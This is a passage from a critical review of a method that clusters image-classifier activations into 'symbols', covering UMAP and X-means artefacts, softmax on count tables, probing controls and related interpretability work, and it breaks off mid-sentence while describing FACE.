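Lee and Vijayan also changed their interpretation of the same counts between versions of the 2024 paper. They first took them as a sign that activation vectors become more homogeneous in deeper layers, and later as a sign that the vectors become less homogeneous. The later interpretation fits their work with self-organising maps, where they measured the distances between codes directly. The counts can't show which interpretation is right, because the limit hides any differences between the later layers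 and UMAP has already discarded most of the information about distances.

X-means is also known to find too many clusters. Hamerly and Elkan, in *Learning the K in K-Means*, showed in experiments that the Bayesian information criterion, which X-means uses as its scoring rule, penalises complexity too weakly. According to *Degrees of Freedom and Model Selection for k-means Clustering* (2018), penalties of this type count only the parameters the model explicitly estimates and so miss part of its complexity.

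The shape of the data also affects the cluster count, because the score assumes round clusters. For example, if 140 points are spread evenly along a straight line in three-dimensional space, cutting the line in half reduces the variance to a quarter. This raises the log-likelihood by 1.5 × ln 4, or 2.08, per point, while dividing the points between two clusters lowers it by ln 2, or 0.69, per point. The net gain is 1.39 per point, or 194 in total, which far exceeds the penalty of 9.9. X-means would accept the split and continue until each piece contained a handful of points, although the line has no gaps. A round blob would stay whole, because halving it reduces the variance much less. A high count may therefore mean that the data contain long, thin shapes.

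### How UMAP can create gaps

Lee and Vijayan look for clusters only in UMAP's output, so UMAP itself may have created some of the gaps between clusters. If a continuous cloud of points has a sparse region, few of UMAP's links cross it, and the force that pushes points apart can split the cloud in two.

*Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors* (2026) tests UMAP on the Swiss roll, a standard test shape made by rolling a flat sheet into a spiral. The sheet has no breaks, but UMAP split it into several disconnected pieces. The paper attributes this mainly to the graph of neighbouring points that UMAP builds at the start. Simply Statistics' *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024) makes the same criticism with a simpler example, 100 random points from a single bell-shaped distribution.

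Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied what happens to points that lie between groups. Most of their experiments use t-SNE, an older method that works in a similar way, but they found the same kinds of distortion in related methods. They moved a point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping groups. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position in the output jumped from one cluster to the other. Ambiguous points therefore look as if they clearly belong to one group. When they applied t-SNE to ResNet18 features, some pictures of plain textures landed in compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars.

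A gap in the output is also a poor guide to the size of the gap in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strong clusters and data with arbitrarily weak ones can give exactly the same t-SNE output, because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. UMAP similarly gives neighbours at distances 102, 103 and 105 the same link weights as neighbours at 2, 3 and 5, although the first three are almost equally far away.

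In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) clustered the activations of a neural network that decodes radio signals. They used HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and can leave others unassigned. In one late layer, it found 139 clusters, some of which corresponded to very clean or very noisy signals. After UMAP had reduced the same activations to five dimensions, HDBSCAN found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split connected regions of the data. In an earlier layer, with settings chosen to leave few samples unassigned, HDBSCAN put nearly all the samples into one large cluster, and the activations varied continuously with the signal-to-noise ratio.

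Clusters are more plausible in an image classifier, because dogs and trucks are separate categories, whereas radio noise is continuous. Tuononen and colleagues also tested ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs. With the settings recommended in earlier work, HDBSCAN left between 73% and 95% of the images unassigned. This doesn't prove that the clusters are absent, because points in a space with many dimensions are so sparse that dense regions are hard to detect.

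That difficulty is the main argument for using UMAP. In an example with handwritten digits from the UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering*, HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of the images to clusters when each image was described by 50 numbers, though it got almost all of those right. After UMAP, it assigned 99%, and the clusters scored 0.92 against the ten digits on the adjusted Rand index, where a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. K-means on the raw pixels scored 0.37. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) also recommends using UMAP before density-based clustering, on the view that clusters are the connected pieces of a dataset.

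UMAP can reveal real groups, but it can also create false ones. Lee and Vijayan use 50 neighbours per point, which follows the UMAP documentation's advice and should suppress some of the spurious fine structure. But they set the minimum distance to 0.1, while the documentation recommends a value at or near 0 for clustering. More importantly, its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes k-means as a poor choice after UMAP because the resulting clusters are often not round, and the same objection applies to X-means.

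### Checks that would help

One check that takes little computation is to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and different samples of training images. Borders between real clumps would stay in the same places, whereas borders in the evenly filled cube would move from run to run. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two runs agree. If there were 78 clumps and the algorithm had to make 1,000 clusters, the borders inside the clumps would still move, so researchers should run this check with several numbers of clusters. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the clumps are real, since k-means may cut a long, continuous cloud in the same places every time.

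Researchers could also leave out UMAP and apply k-means directly to the 512-number vectors. If the same vectors were still grouped together and the symbols predicted classes equally well, UMAP would be unlikely to have created the groups. If the groups changed completely, the claim that they exist in the network would be hard to defend.

A third check would be to shuffle the values of each channel among all the vectors. This keeps each channel's range of values but destroys the combinations that are supposed to make up a symbol. If X-means still reached 1,000 clusters on the shuffled data, the original count would be no evidence of symbols. But shuffling also removes ordinary correlations between channels, which alone could make the real data differ from the shuffled data. A stricter comparison would use random vectors drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and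 correlations as the real ones. Tools such as EMBEDR and scDEED, which Liu and colleagues review, already use shuffled data to identify unreliable points in the output of UMAP and similar methods.

Doimo and colleagues' density-peak method would be a more direct test, because it needs neither UMAP nor a preset number of clusters. Applying it to Lee and Vijayan's patch vectors could show whether a lion's mane and a lion's eye form separate peaks in the fourth block or all the lion patches belong to the same peak.

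## Symbols and what can be read from them

Clusters can help predict an image's class even if their borders are arbitrary, much as postcodes help predict household income. Lee and Vijayan turn clusters into predictions by starting from assumptions about how a network stores information, then building a table that links each cluster to the classes it occurs with.

### Four assumptions

The first version of Lee and Vijayan's 2024 paper assumes that:

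- symbols are spread across a layer's channels;
- each activation pattern H is a symbol plus a residual, H = S + ε;
- the number of symbols is finite and far smaller than the number of possible patterns;
- each symbol belongs to a limited area of the picture.

There is good evidence that networks spread information across channels. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found some directions in activation space (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to interpret than any individual neuron. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) extracted about 32,000 concepts from DINO, an image model trained without labels, and found that they were distributed over many neurons.

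However, some single neurons respond to complex features that people can recognise, and Lee and Vijayan accept that some symbols may belong to single neurons. Their method could easily miss such symbols. If two patches differ by 2 in the one channel that carries a symbol, and by a meaningless 0.2 in each of the other 511 channels, the meaningless differences alone put the patches 4.5 apart (0.2 × √511). These differences then affect which patches UMAP treats as neighbours more than the symbol does.

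The equation H = S + ε is more doubtful. It allows each location only one symbol and treats everything else as noise, but a patch that is half mane and half grass would more naturally be a mixture of two symbols. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes, on preliminary evidence, that DINO's activations are such mixtures, with each patch behaving like a weighted average of several typical patterns.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compares three ways of describing penultimate-layer activations as concepts, using three networks. K-means assigns each activation exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes it as a sum of components with positive or negative weights, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does the same without negative weights. K-means gave the simplest descriptions. The concepts found by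 k-means and NMF stayed similar across different subsets of the data, while those found by PCA were unstable. The paper favours NMF as a compromise, although it no longer limits each activation to one concept.

Lee and Vijayan argued in their work on self-organising maps that the network's own additions average out the noise. That may be true of random noise, but the grass in a patch contributes consistently and wouldn't cancel out. Their method also gives no direct measure of ε, because the cluster centres lie in UMAP's three-dimensional space while H has 512 components. One could instead replace each vector with the average of the original vectors in its cluster, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes.

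The assumption that there are finitely many symbols matters only if the number is small, since a computer can represent only finitely many patterns anyway. In support, Lee and Vijayan cite a PCA result that a few components account for most of the variation between images in the first block of each network, while later blocks need more. But PCA is a poor guide to the number of codes, because it measures how many directions the data spread in. Points that fill a flat disc need only two components, however many points there are, while 78 isolated points can need as many as 77.

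Whether symbols are local depends on the receptive field, the part of the picture that can influence an activation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) calculates its width in the last block of several ResNets, including a wide ResNet50 (427 pixels), ResNet34 (899) and ResNet152 (1,451). All three widths are larger than a 224-pixel picture, so an activation in that block can in principle depend on most or all of the picture.

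In practice, the pixels near the centre of a receptive field matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) reports a search of at least a million patches per layer for those with the most similar features. The matches looked alike at the centres of their receptive fields, although these covered large parts of the pictures. Locality is therefore a reasonable approximation, but Lee and Vijayan concede that other objects and the background provide context and that their method ignores links between symbols.

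### From symbols to a class

The correlation map, CM, is a table with a row for each symbol and a column for each class. All cells start at zero. For each of the nine symbols in every region of interest in the training images, Lee and Vijayan add 1 to the cell in that symbol's row and the column for the image's label. CM(i, j) is then the number of times symbol i occurred with class j.

To classify a new region, they first apply softmax to each row:

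P(j | i) = exp(CM(i, j)) / Σ_n exp(CM(i, n)),

where n runs over all 78 classes. They then average these values over the region's nine symbols S₁ to S₉:

P(j) = (1/9) · Σ_q P(j | S_q)

The symbol-based prediction is the class with the highest P(j).

Applying softmax to raw counts has a large effect. Suppose a symbol occurred 40 times with jaguars, 35 times with leopards and never with anything else. As frequencies, these counts give 0.53 for jaguar and 0.47 for leopard, so the symbol hardly distinguishes the two. Softmax gives 0.993 and 0.007, because the ratio between its values is e raised to the difference between the counts, and e⁵ is about 148. The table shows other cases, again with zero counts for the remaining 76 classes.

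| Count with jaguars | Count with leopards | Jaguar's share of the counts | Jaguar's value after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 35 | 0.53 | 0.993 |
| 80 | 70 | 0.53 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The softmax values are poor estimates of probability. Doubling the training data, as in the third row, makes the symbol's class look almost certain, although the proportions are unchanged. A rare symbol that has occurred only with jaguars gets just 0.21, because the 77 classes with a count of zero each contribute e⁰ = 1 to the denominator.

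An average cluster holds around 140 vectors, so its most common class will often lead by more than a few counts. The published formula then gives that class a score close to 1, and the average over nine symbols is close to the fraction of symbols for which each class leads. This can change the prediction. Suppose a leopard image produces five symbols with the 40–35 record above and four that occurred 5 times with jaguars and 70 times with leopards. Averaging the frequencies gives leopard 0.67 and jaguar 0.33. The published formula gives jaguar 0.55 and leopard 0.45, because it weights the five narrow jaguar leads almost as heavily as the four large leopard leads.

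Lee and Vijayan kept the formula in 2025. A simple alternative would be to divide each count by its row total, perhaps after adding a small constant to every cell to avoid overconfident scores for rare symbols. This might make little difference to accuracy if most symbols are clearly associated with one class, but it would matter more when the score is used as a measure of confidence.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

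In the four networks that Lee and Vijayan examined, symbols from the fourth layer gave the correct class for about 80% of the test regions. Accuracy was much lower in earlier layers, but still significantly above the 1.3% expected from random guessing among 78 classes.

A method that always recognised the broad group, such as dogs or trucks, but guessed among the group's six classes would score about 17%. The fourth layer's symbols score far higher, so they must help to separate similar classes, such as different breeds of toy dog. The correlation maps suggest that the earlier layers do worse because most of their symbols occur with a broad range of classes. Symbols that occur mainly with one class are rare in early layers and more common in late ones.

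Lee and Vijayan warn against comparing the 80% with the networks' usual accuracy, because an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. For a fairer comparison, in their 2025 paper they removed the outputs for all classes except the same 78 and measured the networks' accuracy on those: 86.3% for ResNet18, 87.4% for VGG19, 88.5% for DenseNet121 and 90.6% for ResNet50. Reading the class from nine cluster numbers is therefore roughly six to eleven percentage points less accurate, a modest loss for such heavy compression.

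That comparison still favours the symbols in one respect. The networks classified whole photographs, while the symbols came from boxes around the object, and the 2025 paper indicates that the earlier study used the true labels to find those boxes in the test images. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cab, the true label identifies which one to look at. A user with a new photograph wouldn't have that label. The true labels were also available in the test on attacked images, where Lee and Vijayan report similar accuracy.

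### Predicting the network's own answers

Lee and Vijayan also filled in the correlation map with the network's predictions on the training images instead of the true labels. They found that the symbols could then predict how the network would classify test images. They suggest that the network may use symbols to make its decisions.

Much of this agreement is unavoidable when the network and the symbols are both usually right. If the network is right on 86% of images and its symbols on 80%, both must be right on at least 66%, and on those images they agree. The two versions of the map may also be nearly the same, because Lee and Vijayan built their clusters from training images that the network had classified correctly, and for those images the prediction is the true label.

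The network's mistakes would be more informative. Suppose it calls a leopard a jaguar. If the symbols also indicate jaguar, they reflect something about this network's processing. If they indicate leopard, they are a second classifier that uses the same activations. Reporting how often the symbols agree with the network, separately for its correct and incorrect answers, would distinguish these cases, but symbols that predict the network's answer well might still not explain it.

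### Adding classes without retraining

A network normally needs further training to learn a new class, and this can make it forget old ones. Since a correlation map consists only of counts, one can build a map for new classes without changing the network or the clusters. Lee and Vijayan call this temporary learning and propose using it until the network can be properly retrained.

Lee and Vijayan tested it on 18 classes from NINCO, a collection of images chosen to fall outside ImageNet's classes. A segmentation model was given the true class names and located the objects. Lee and Vijayan assigned the resulting patches to the existing symbols. For each of 100 random splits, they built a map from half of the data and predicted the classes of the other half. Accuracy was around 40% to 50% in all four networks, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 equally common classes. The networks differed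 noticeably, and Lee and Vijayan don't know why.

This result shows that the symbols are useful beyond the 78 classes they were derived from. An unfamiliar animal presumably shares fur, legs or colours with familiar ones, and its mixture of symbols can identify it even though no symbol was made for it.

Lee and Vijayan describe splitting the symbols, and the test would be too easy if regions from one photograph could end up in both halves. They also predicted only among the 18 new classes. A system in real use would have to choose among old and new classes together, which is harder because they share symbols. A useful baseline would be to average the original activation vectors for each new class and assign test images to the nearest average. This would also require no retraining, and it would show how much accuracy is lost in the conversion to symbols.

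Softmax on raw counts is also least suitable when there are few examples. With 18 classes, a symbol seen once gives its class a value of only 0.14, while a symbol seen ten times with the same class gives it 0.999. Common symbols would therefore dominate the prediction, even if rare ones were just as reliable.

### What "symbol" means here

In this method, a symbol is a cluster number. Lee and Vijayan (2025) say they call the nine indices symbols because the indices can effectively represent an image. The numbers are arbitrary, so a symbol's link to a class comes entirely from its row of counts in the correlation map.

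A human concept, such as "striped" or "has wheels", is something a person can recognise and apply to new pictures. Some methods start from such concepts. For example, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Lee and Vijayan describe, trains a second model on examples that people have annotated as having or lacking a concept, to find the matching direction in the network's activations. Lee and Vijayan instead cluster the activations themselves, so a person may not see what the patches in a cluster have in common. In 2024, they chose the word "symbol" to distinguish the network's own codes from recognisable concepts.

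Logic and computer science use the word "symbol" in a stronger sense. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) defines a symbol as a single entity with a defined meaning, which can combine with others according to rules. The meaning of a combination depends on its parts and on the rule. For example, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols but have different values.

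Lee and Vijayan's symbols have no such rules. The average over nine symbols ignores their order, so a lion with its head and tail swapped would get the same prediction as a normal one if its patches kept the same symbols. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the same limitation in theories that treat an activation vector as a plain sum of concepts. Such a sum can record that a list contains 2, 1 and 7, but not their order.

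### Evidence for symbols that combine

Some neural networks appear to have internal symbols in something like the stronger sense. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for representations made of fillers and roles. A filler is an element, such as a word or a letter, and a role is its position in a structure. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" fills the role of object.

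Their hypothesis is that a network's activation vector E is approximately

E = W · (Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i the vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every component of one by every component of the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

For example, the numbers 1 and 3 can represent the letters A and C, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can represent the first and second positions. The pair CA then becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the letter values without the position vectors would give 4 for both pairs.

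The method, DISCOVER, has three steps. The researchers first propose a set of roles for the task. They then train the vectors, W and b so that the formula reproduces the target network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the real activations with the formula's output, let the network continue from there and check whether it still gives the right answer. This last step tests whether the formula has captured the information that the network uses. Lee and Vijayan's correlation map doesn't include this replacement, but their clustering has the advantage of not needing symbols to be proposed in advance.

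McCoy and colleagues first applied DISCOVER to four types of small network, including Transformers, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each role recorded a letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula preserved at least 97.3% accuracy on average for every combination of network and task. It did poorly when all letters had the same role.

They then found similar structure in seven large language models, at the full stops that follow lists and sentences. They studied one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail on six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced its representations of the variable parts of the input in all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

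Two further tests examined whether the parts work separately. In the first, McCoy and colleagues edited individual fillers and roles. For instance, if a sentence says that a clever doctor helped a lawyer, one can subtract the vector for "clever" as a description of the subject and add the vector for "clever" as a description of the object. The model should then behave as if the lawyer were clever. Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

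In the second test, they withheld some combinations while fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third position, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network stored every letter-and-position pair as a separate item, the formula could only place the withheld letters at random, and with three such letters it would be right one time in six. The formula did better than chance for almost all the networks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS among the exceptions. This is evidence that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically.

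McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are only approximately symbolic, partly because the edits sometimes fail. Their other evidence comes from a separate decoder that they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the activations at the final full stop. It recovered 71% of the sentences from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% from the formula's cleaner version of the same activations. The real activations seem to contain the symbolic structure, with deviations that may be noise or may serve some other purpose.

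The study includes no image classifiers, so it doesn't directly support Lee and Vijayan's symbols, but one of its control experiments suggests why an unordered list might still work well for them. When McCoy and colleagues trained their small networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, the formula with a single shared role was a good approximation. Recognising a lion may be similar, because a mane, an eye and a paw suggest a lion in almost any arrangement. Deciding whether the lion is to the left of a jeep would require symbols that also record position.

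## Whether symbols make a decision transparent

A list of symbols could make a classifier's decision more transparent in three senses. The symbols might predict the decision, a person might be able to say what they stand for, or the decision might depend on them, so that changing a symbol would change the answer. Any of these can hold without the others. A barometer predicts rain and most people can read it, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Conversely, a network's decision may well depend on a pattern that nobody can name.

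### The argument from prediction

Lee and Vijayan's results are mostly about prediction. Lee had already argued in 2019 that prediction leads to transparency. In outline, the argument is:

1. The library network predicts a classifier's answers to new images from the activation patterns of a hidden layer.
2. An algorithm that can predict the answers must have captured the codes that are crucial to the decisions.
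3. Knowing these codes helps people understand how the classifier decides.

Lee's experiments support the claim about prediction, especially for later layers. But an algorithm doesn't always need a network's own codes to predict its answers. Any second classifier that is usually right will agree with the first on most images, even without access to its activations. The library does have that access, but much of its success could likewise come from the resemblance between images of the same class.

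It is also doubtful that having the codes would lead to understanding. Even if the library held exactly the right codes, they would be long lists of numbers, and a person would still need some way to read them. Lee concedes that the correlations may not fully explain how a network operates.

### Predicting the class with an arbitrary code

Lee and Vijayan describe their symbols as hash keys for a look-up table. A hash function turns data into a short code by a fixed rule, which need not relate to what the data mean. The hash functions used to protect passwords would be useless here, because they give unrelated codes to nearly identical inputs, so a new image's key would almost never be in the table. Some others usually give similar inputs the same key.

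For example, one could draw ten random planes through the origin of the 512-dimensional activation space and record which side of each plane a vector lies on. The ten results form a key with 1,024 possible values, about as many as there are symbols. The probability that a random plane separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors 18 degrees apart therefore get the same key with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and two vectors at right angles do so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%.

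If patches of the same class tend to point in similar directions, these keys will be associated with classes. A table of how often each key occurs with each class would then predict the class much better than chance, though probably less well than clusters fitted to the data. But the network can't have used planes drawn at random after its training. If key 613 occurred mostly with jaguars, that would show that jaguar patches lie close together in that layer, but it wouldn't explain why the network answered "jaguar".

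In a related experiment, He, Lei and colleagues (2021, *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*) recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, not how strongly it responded. On handwritten digits, k-means clustering of these patterns identified the digit with an accuracy of 98.3% to 99.95% for four of five convolutional networks, and 69.9% for the fifth. Nearly every training image had its own pattern, so the information lay in the similarity between patterns. The experiment shows how much a very crude summary of the activations can predict, although digits are easy to tell apart and the on/off patterns, unlike the random planes, are part of the network's computation.

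Lee and Vijayan could use random keys as a baseline. If the symbols predicted the class no better than the keys did, the symbols' accuracy would not be evidence for functional clusters.

### Control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. The correlation map is in effect a probe for the class. Work on language models has shown that a probe's score can be due more to the probe than to the network.

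Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the representations of the language model ELMo. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

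| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

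A similar control is possible for symbols. A researcher could split the 78 classes at random into two groups of roughly equal size. Nothing would lead the network to represent these groups, but symbols that identify the class 80% of the time would still identify the group about 90% of the time, because roughly half of the wrong classes would be in the right group. High accuracy in predicting a property from symbols is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that property.

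Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this point in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored almost the same on models trained on sentences with mixed tenses.

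Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy in predicting tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance. An image classifier could likewise carry information about lighting or background that its output layer does not use, and clusters based on that information might still correlate with some classes.

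### What the symbols show about each layer

These objections are weaker if the aim is to describe a layer rather than explain a particular decision. In Lee and Vijayan's results, class-specific symbols become more common with depth, and symbol-based predictions become more accurate. With 1,000 clusters per layer, accuracy was 22%, 27%, 47% and just over 80% in ResNet18's four blocks. Both trends help locate where in the network class information becomes easy to read. Random keys might show a similar rise, so the results are better evidence about the layers than about the clusters.

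Lee's confusion index gives more detail, because it shows which classes a layer fails to separate. For two digits a and b, it is

CI(a, b) = average of exp(P_b) / exp(P_a),

where P_a and P_b are the library's scores for the two digits. The average runs over images of a that the library classified correctly. A value near 0 means that the layer's patterns clearly favour a, and a value near 1 means that b scores almost as well.

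The network in this experiment had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. The index for images of a 9 was high in the first convolutional layer, still fairly high in the second, and lower in the first fully connected layer. The confusion of 4 with 9 stood out in all three. Lee found the same pattern with a different similarity threshold.

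Lee's explanation is that a 9 shares local features with several other digits, and a small filter can't detect how those features are arranged. A fully connected layer can compare distant parts of the image. This is a plausible account of the layers' different roles, which the final answer alone wouldn't reveal.

The index has technical problems, though. Because it averages ratios, it can depend on a few ambiguous images. For example, 99 ratios of 0.001 and one of 0.9 average about 0.01. It also covers only correctly classified images, which leaves out the worst confusions.

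Comparing layers is even harder. Suppose the three most similar library entries all favour 9, each with a similarity of 0.8 and weights of +1 for 9 and −1 for 4. The scores are then 2.4 and −2.4, and the ratio is e^(−4.8), or 0.008. If the weights were +2 and −2, the ratio would be 0.00007, although all three entries still favour 9. Weights tend to be larger in layers where many training images produce nearly identical patterns, so part of the decline in later layers may come from larger weights.

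Lee suggests using the library to repair networks, for example by adding filters to a layer that confuses two classes. This would be a good test of the explanation. If adding filters to the first layer reduced the errors on 9s more than adding the same number elsewhere, the confusion index would have identified a real bottleneck.

### Finding out what a cluster stands for

Other researchers have had some success connecting clusters with things people recognise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, used a method close to Lee and Vijayan's. They took the activation vector at each location in a layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and clustered these vectors with k-means, separately for each of six kinds of vehicle and without compressing them first. They began with as many clusters as the layer had filters,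 then merged similar clusters.

Many of the clusters corresponded to parts such as wheels or windows. Others responded to several similar-looking parts or to the background, such as sky behind aeroplanes, and a few had no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues estimated that the patches looked alike in about 70% of the clusters, but for only about 30% of single filters. They also used each cluster as a detector for labelled points on the vehicles and measured its average precision, which is 1 if the detector ranks every true example above everything else. For cars, the best clusters averaged 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the best single filters and 0.58 for a detector trained on labelled examples.

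This suggests that many of Lee and Vijayan's symbols could have names too. But their clusters may be less tidy, because they come from 78 classes at once and from vectors that UMAP has reduced to three numbers each. Wang and colleagues restricted each set of clusters to one type of object because this made the results easier to understand.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could recognise such clusters. Its method, ACE, cuts each picture into segments at three levels of detail, enlarges every segment to full size and runs it through the classifier. For each class, it then applies k-means to the activations of 7,250 segments (145 from each of 50 pictures) and removes outliers.

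Thirty people took part in each of two studies. In the first, they saw six segments and had to find the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

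People could therefore see that the segments belonged together, but they agreed less on what the segments showed. Neither study tested whether the clusters helped anyone predict the classifier's answers. *ACE* did find at least one useful surprise: the most important cluster for the class "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked.

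Automatic methods can describe far more clusters than people could inspect individually. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* arranges millions of activations from an image classifier on a grid, averages those in each cell and generates a picture of what the average represents. It labels each cell with the class that the average most supports, according to a linear approximation of the average's effect on the class scores. The correlation map is not connected to the output in this way.

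*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) names individual neurons using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. SemanticLens collects the image patches that most strongly activate a neuron, averages their positions in CLIP's space and finds the closest label. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 patches were enough for a stable average. If no label is close enough, the neuron stays unnamed. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to a particular decision.

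The same procedure could name symbol 212 from the 30 patches nearest its cluster centre. But the name would reflect a similarity that CLIP detects in those patches, and the classifier might be responding to something else they share.

### Rules in place of counts

ERIC and NeSyFOLD describe classifications with logical rules. Both reduce each filter's feature map to one number for its overall strength, and count the filter as on if that number exceeds a threshold. An algorithm then looks for short rules that reproduce the classifications, such as "jaguar if filter 12 is on and filter 80 is off". NeSyFOLD can also name filters by checking which labelled regions of a picture they respond to, and a later version groups similar filters so that one condition covers several.

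Rules can express combinations and exceptions, whereas the correlation map only averages the evidence from separate symbols. Rules are also easier to check against common sense if the filters have sensible names. However, a set of rules that correctly predicts the network's answers on most images may not describe how the network reached them.

NeSyFOLD can avoid this problem by replacing the network's final layers with the rules. The decision then depends on the rules, but it is the decision of a new classifier. The same is true of Lee and Vijayan's symbol-based prediction. Anyone who uses it as the final answer can trace the result to nine rows of counts, but those counts don't explain what the original output layer did.

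There is little evidence on whether symbolic explanations help people. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common forms of explanation. Few of the studies involved human subjects, and evaluation methods varied widely.

### Changing a symbol and watching the output

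A researcher has to intervene on the activations to find out whether a decision depends on a symbol. For example, they could replace the activation vector behind symbol 212 with a typical vector from cluster 640 and run the rest of the network with nothing else changed. If the symbols matter, the output should change in the direction that the correlation map predicts, and replacing the vector with another one from cluster 212 should make little difference. Both checks are necessary because almost any large change to the activations will affect the output.

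For the fourth block of ResNet18, much of this test requires only arithmetic. The network averages the 49 activation vectors v_p and then takes weighted sums, so the score for class c is

score(c) = b_c + (1/49) · Σ_p w_c · v_p,

where w_c and b_c are the output layer's constants for that class. Each location's contribution to each class is therefore known exactly. A researcher could assign a symbol to each of the 49 vectors and compare the contributions of vectors with the same symbol. Suppose one vector with symbol 212 favours jaguar over leopard and another favours leopard by the same amount. The symbol would then miss the very difference on which the decision depends. If the contributions were nearly constant within each cluster, the symbols would capture most of what the output layer uses.

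Lee and Vijayan ran no test of this kind in 2024, and Lee's library reads activations but doesn't change them. Ghorbani and colleagues came closer by changing the pictures. When they removed the segments that belonged to a class's five most important clusters, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted segments from the four most important clusters at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class.

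The collages are good evidence that the clusters contain features the classifier relies on. The results of the removal test are harder to interpret, since a picture with holes is unlike anything in the training data and might confuse the classifier for that reason alone. Both tests also change pixels, so they don't show that the network stores the features as separate clusters.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) intervened on the activations themselves. Like several earlier methods, FACE describes each activation vector as a sum of concepts with non-negative weights. Using images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, Bhusal and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from the concepts and passed them to the output layer to check whether the predictions changed. After reconstruction with an earlier method, CRAFT, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40%. With FACE, it stayed at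 100% for every class.

CRAFT fails because it only tries to make the rebuilt vectors similar to the originals, and a small error in a direction to which the output layer is sensitive can change the answer. FACE adds a second goal. It minimises

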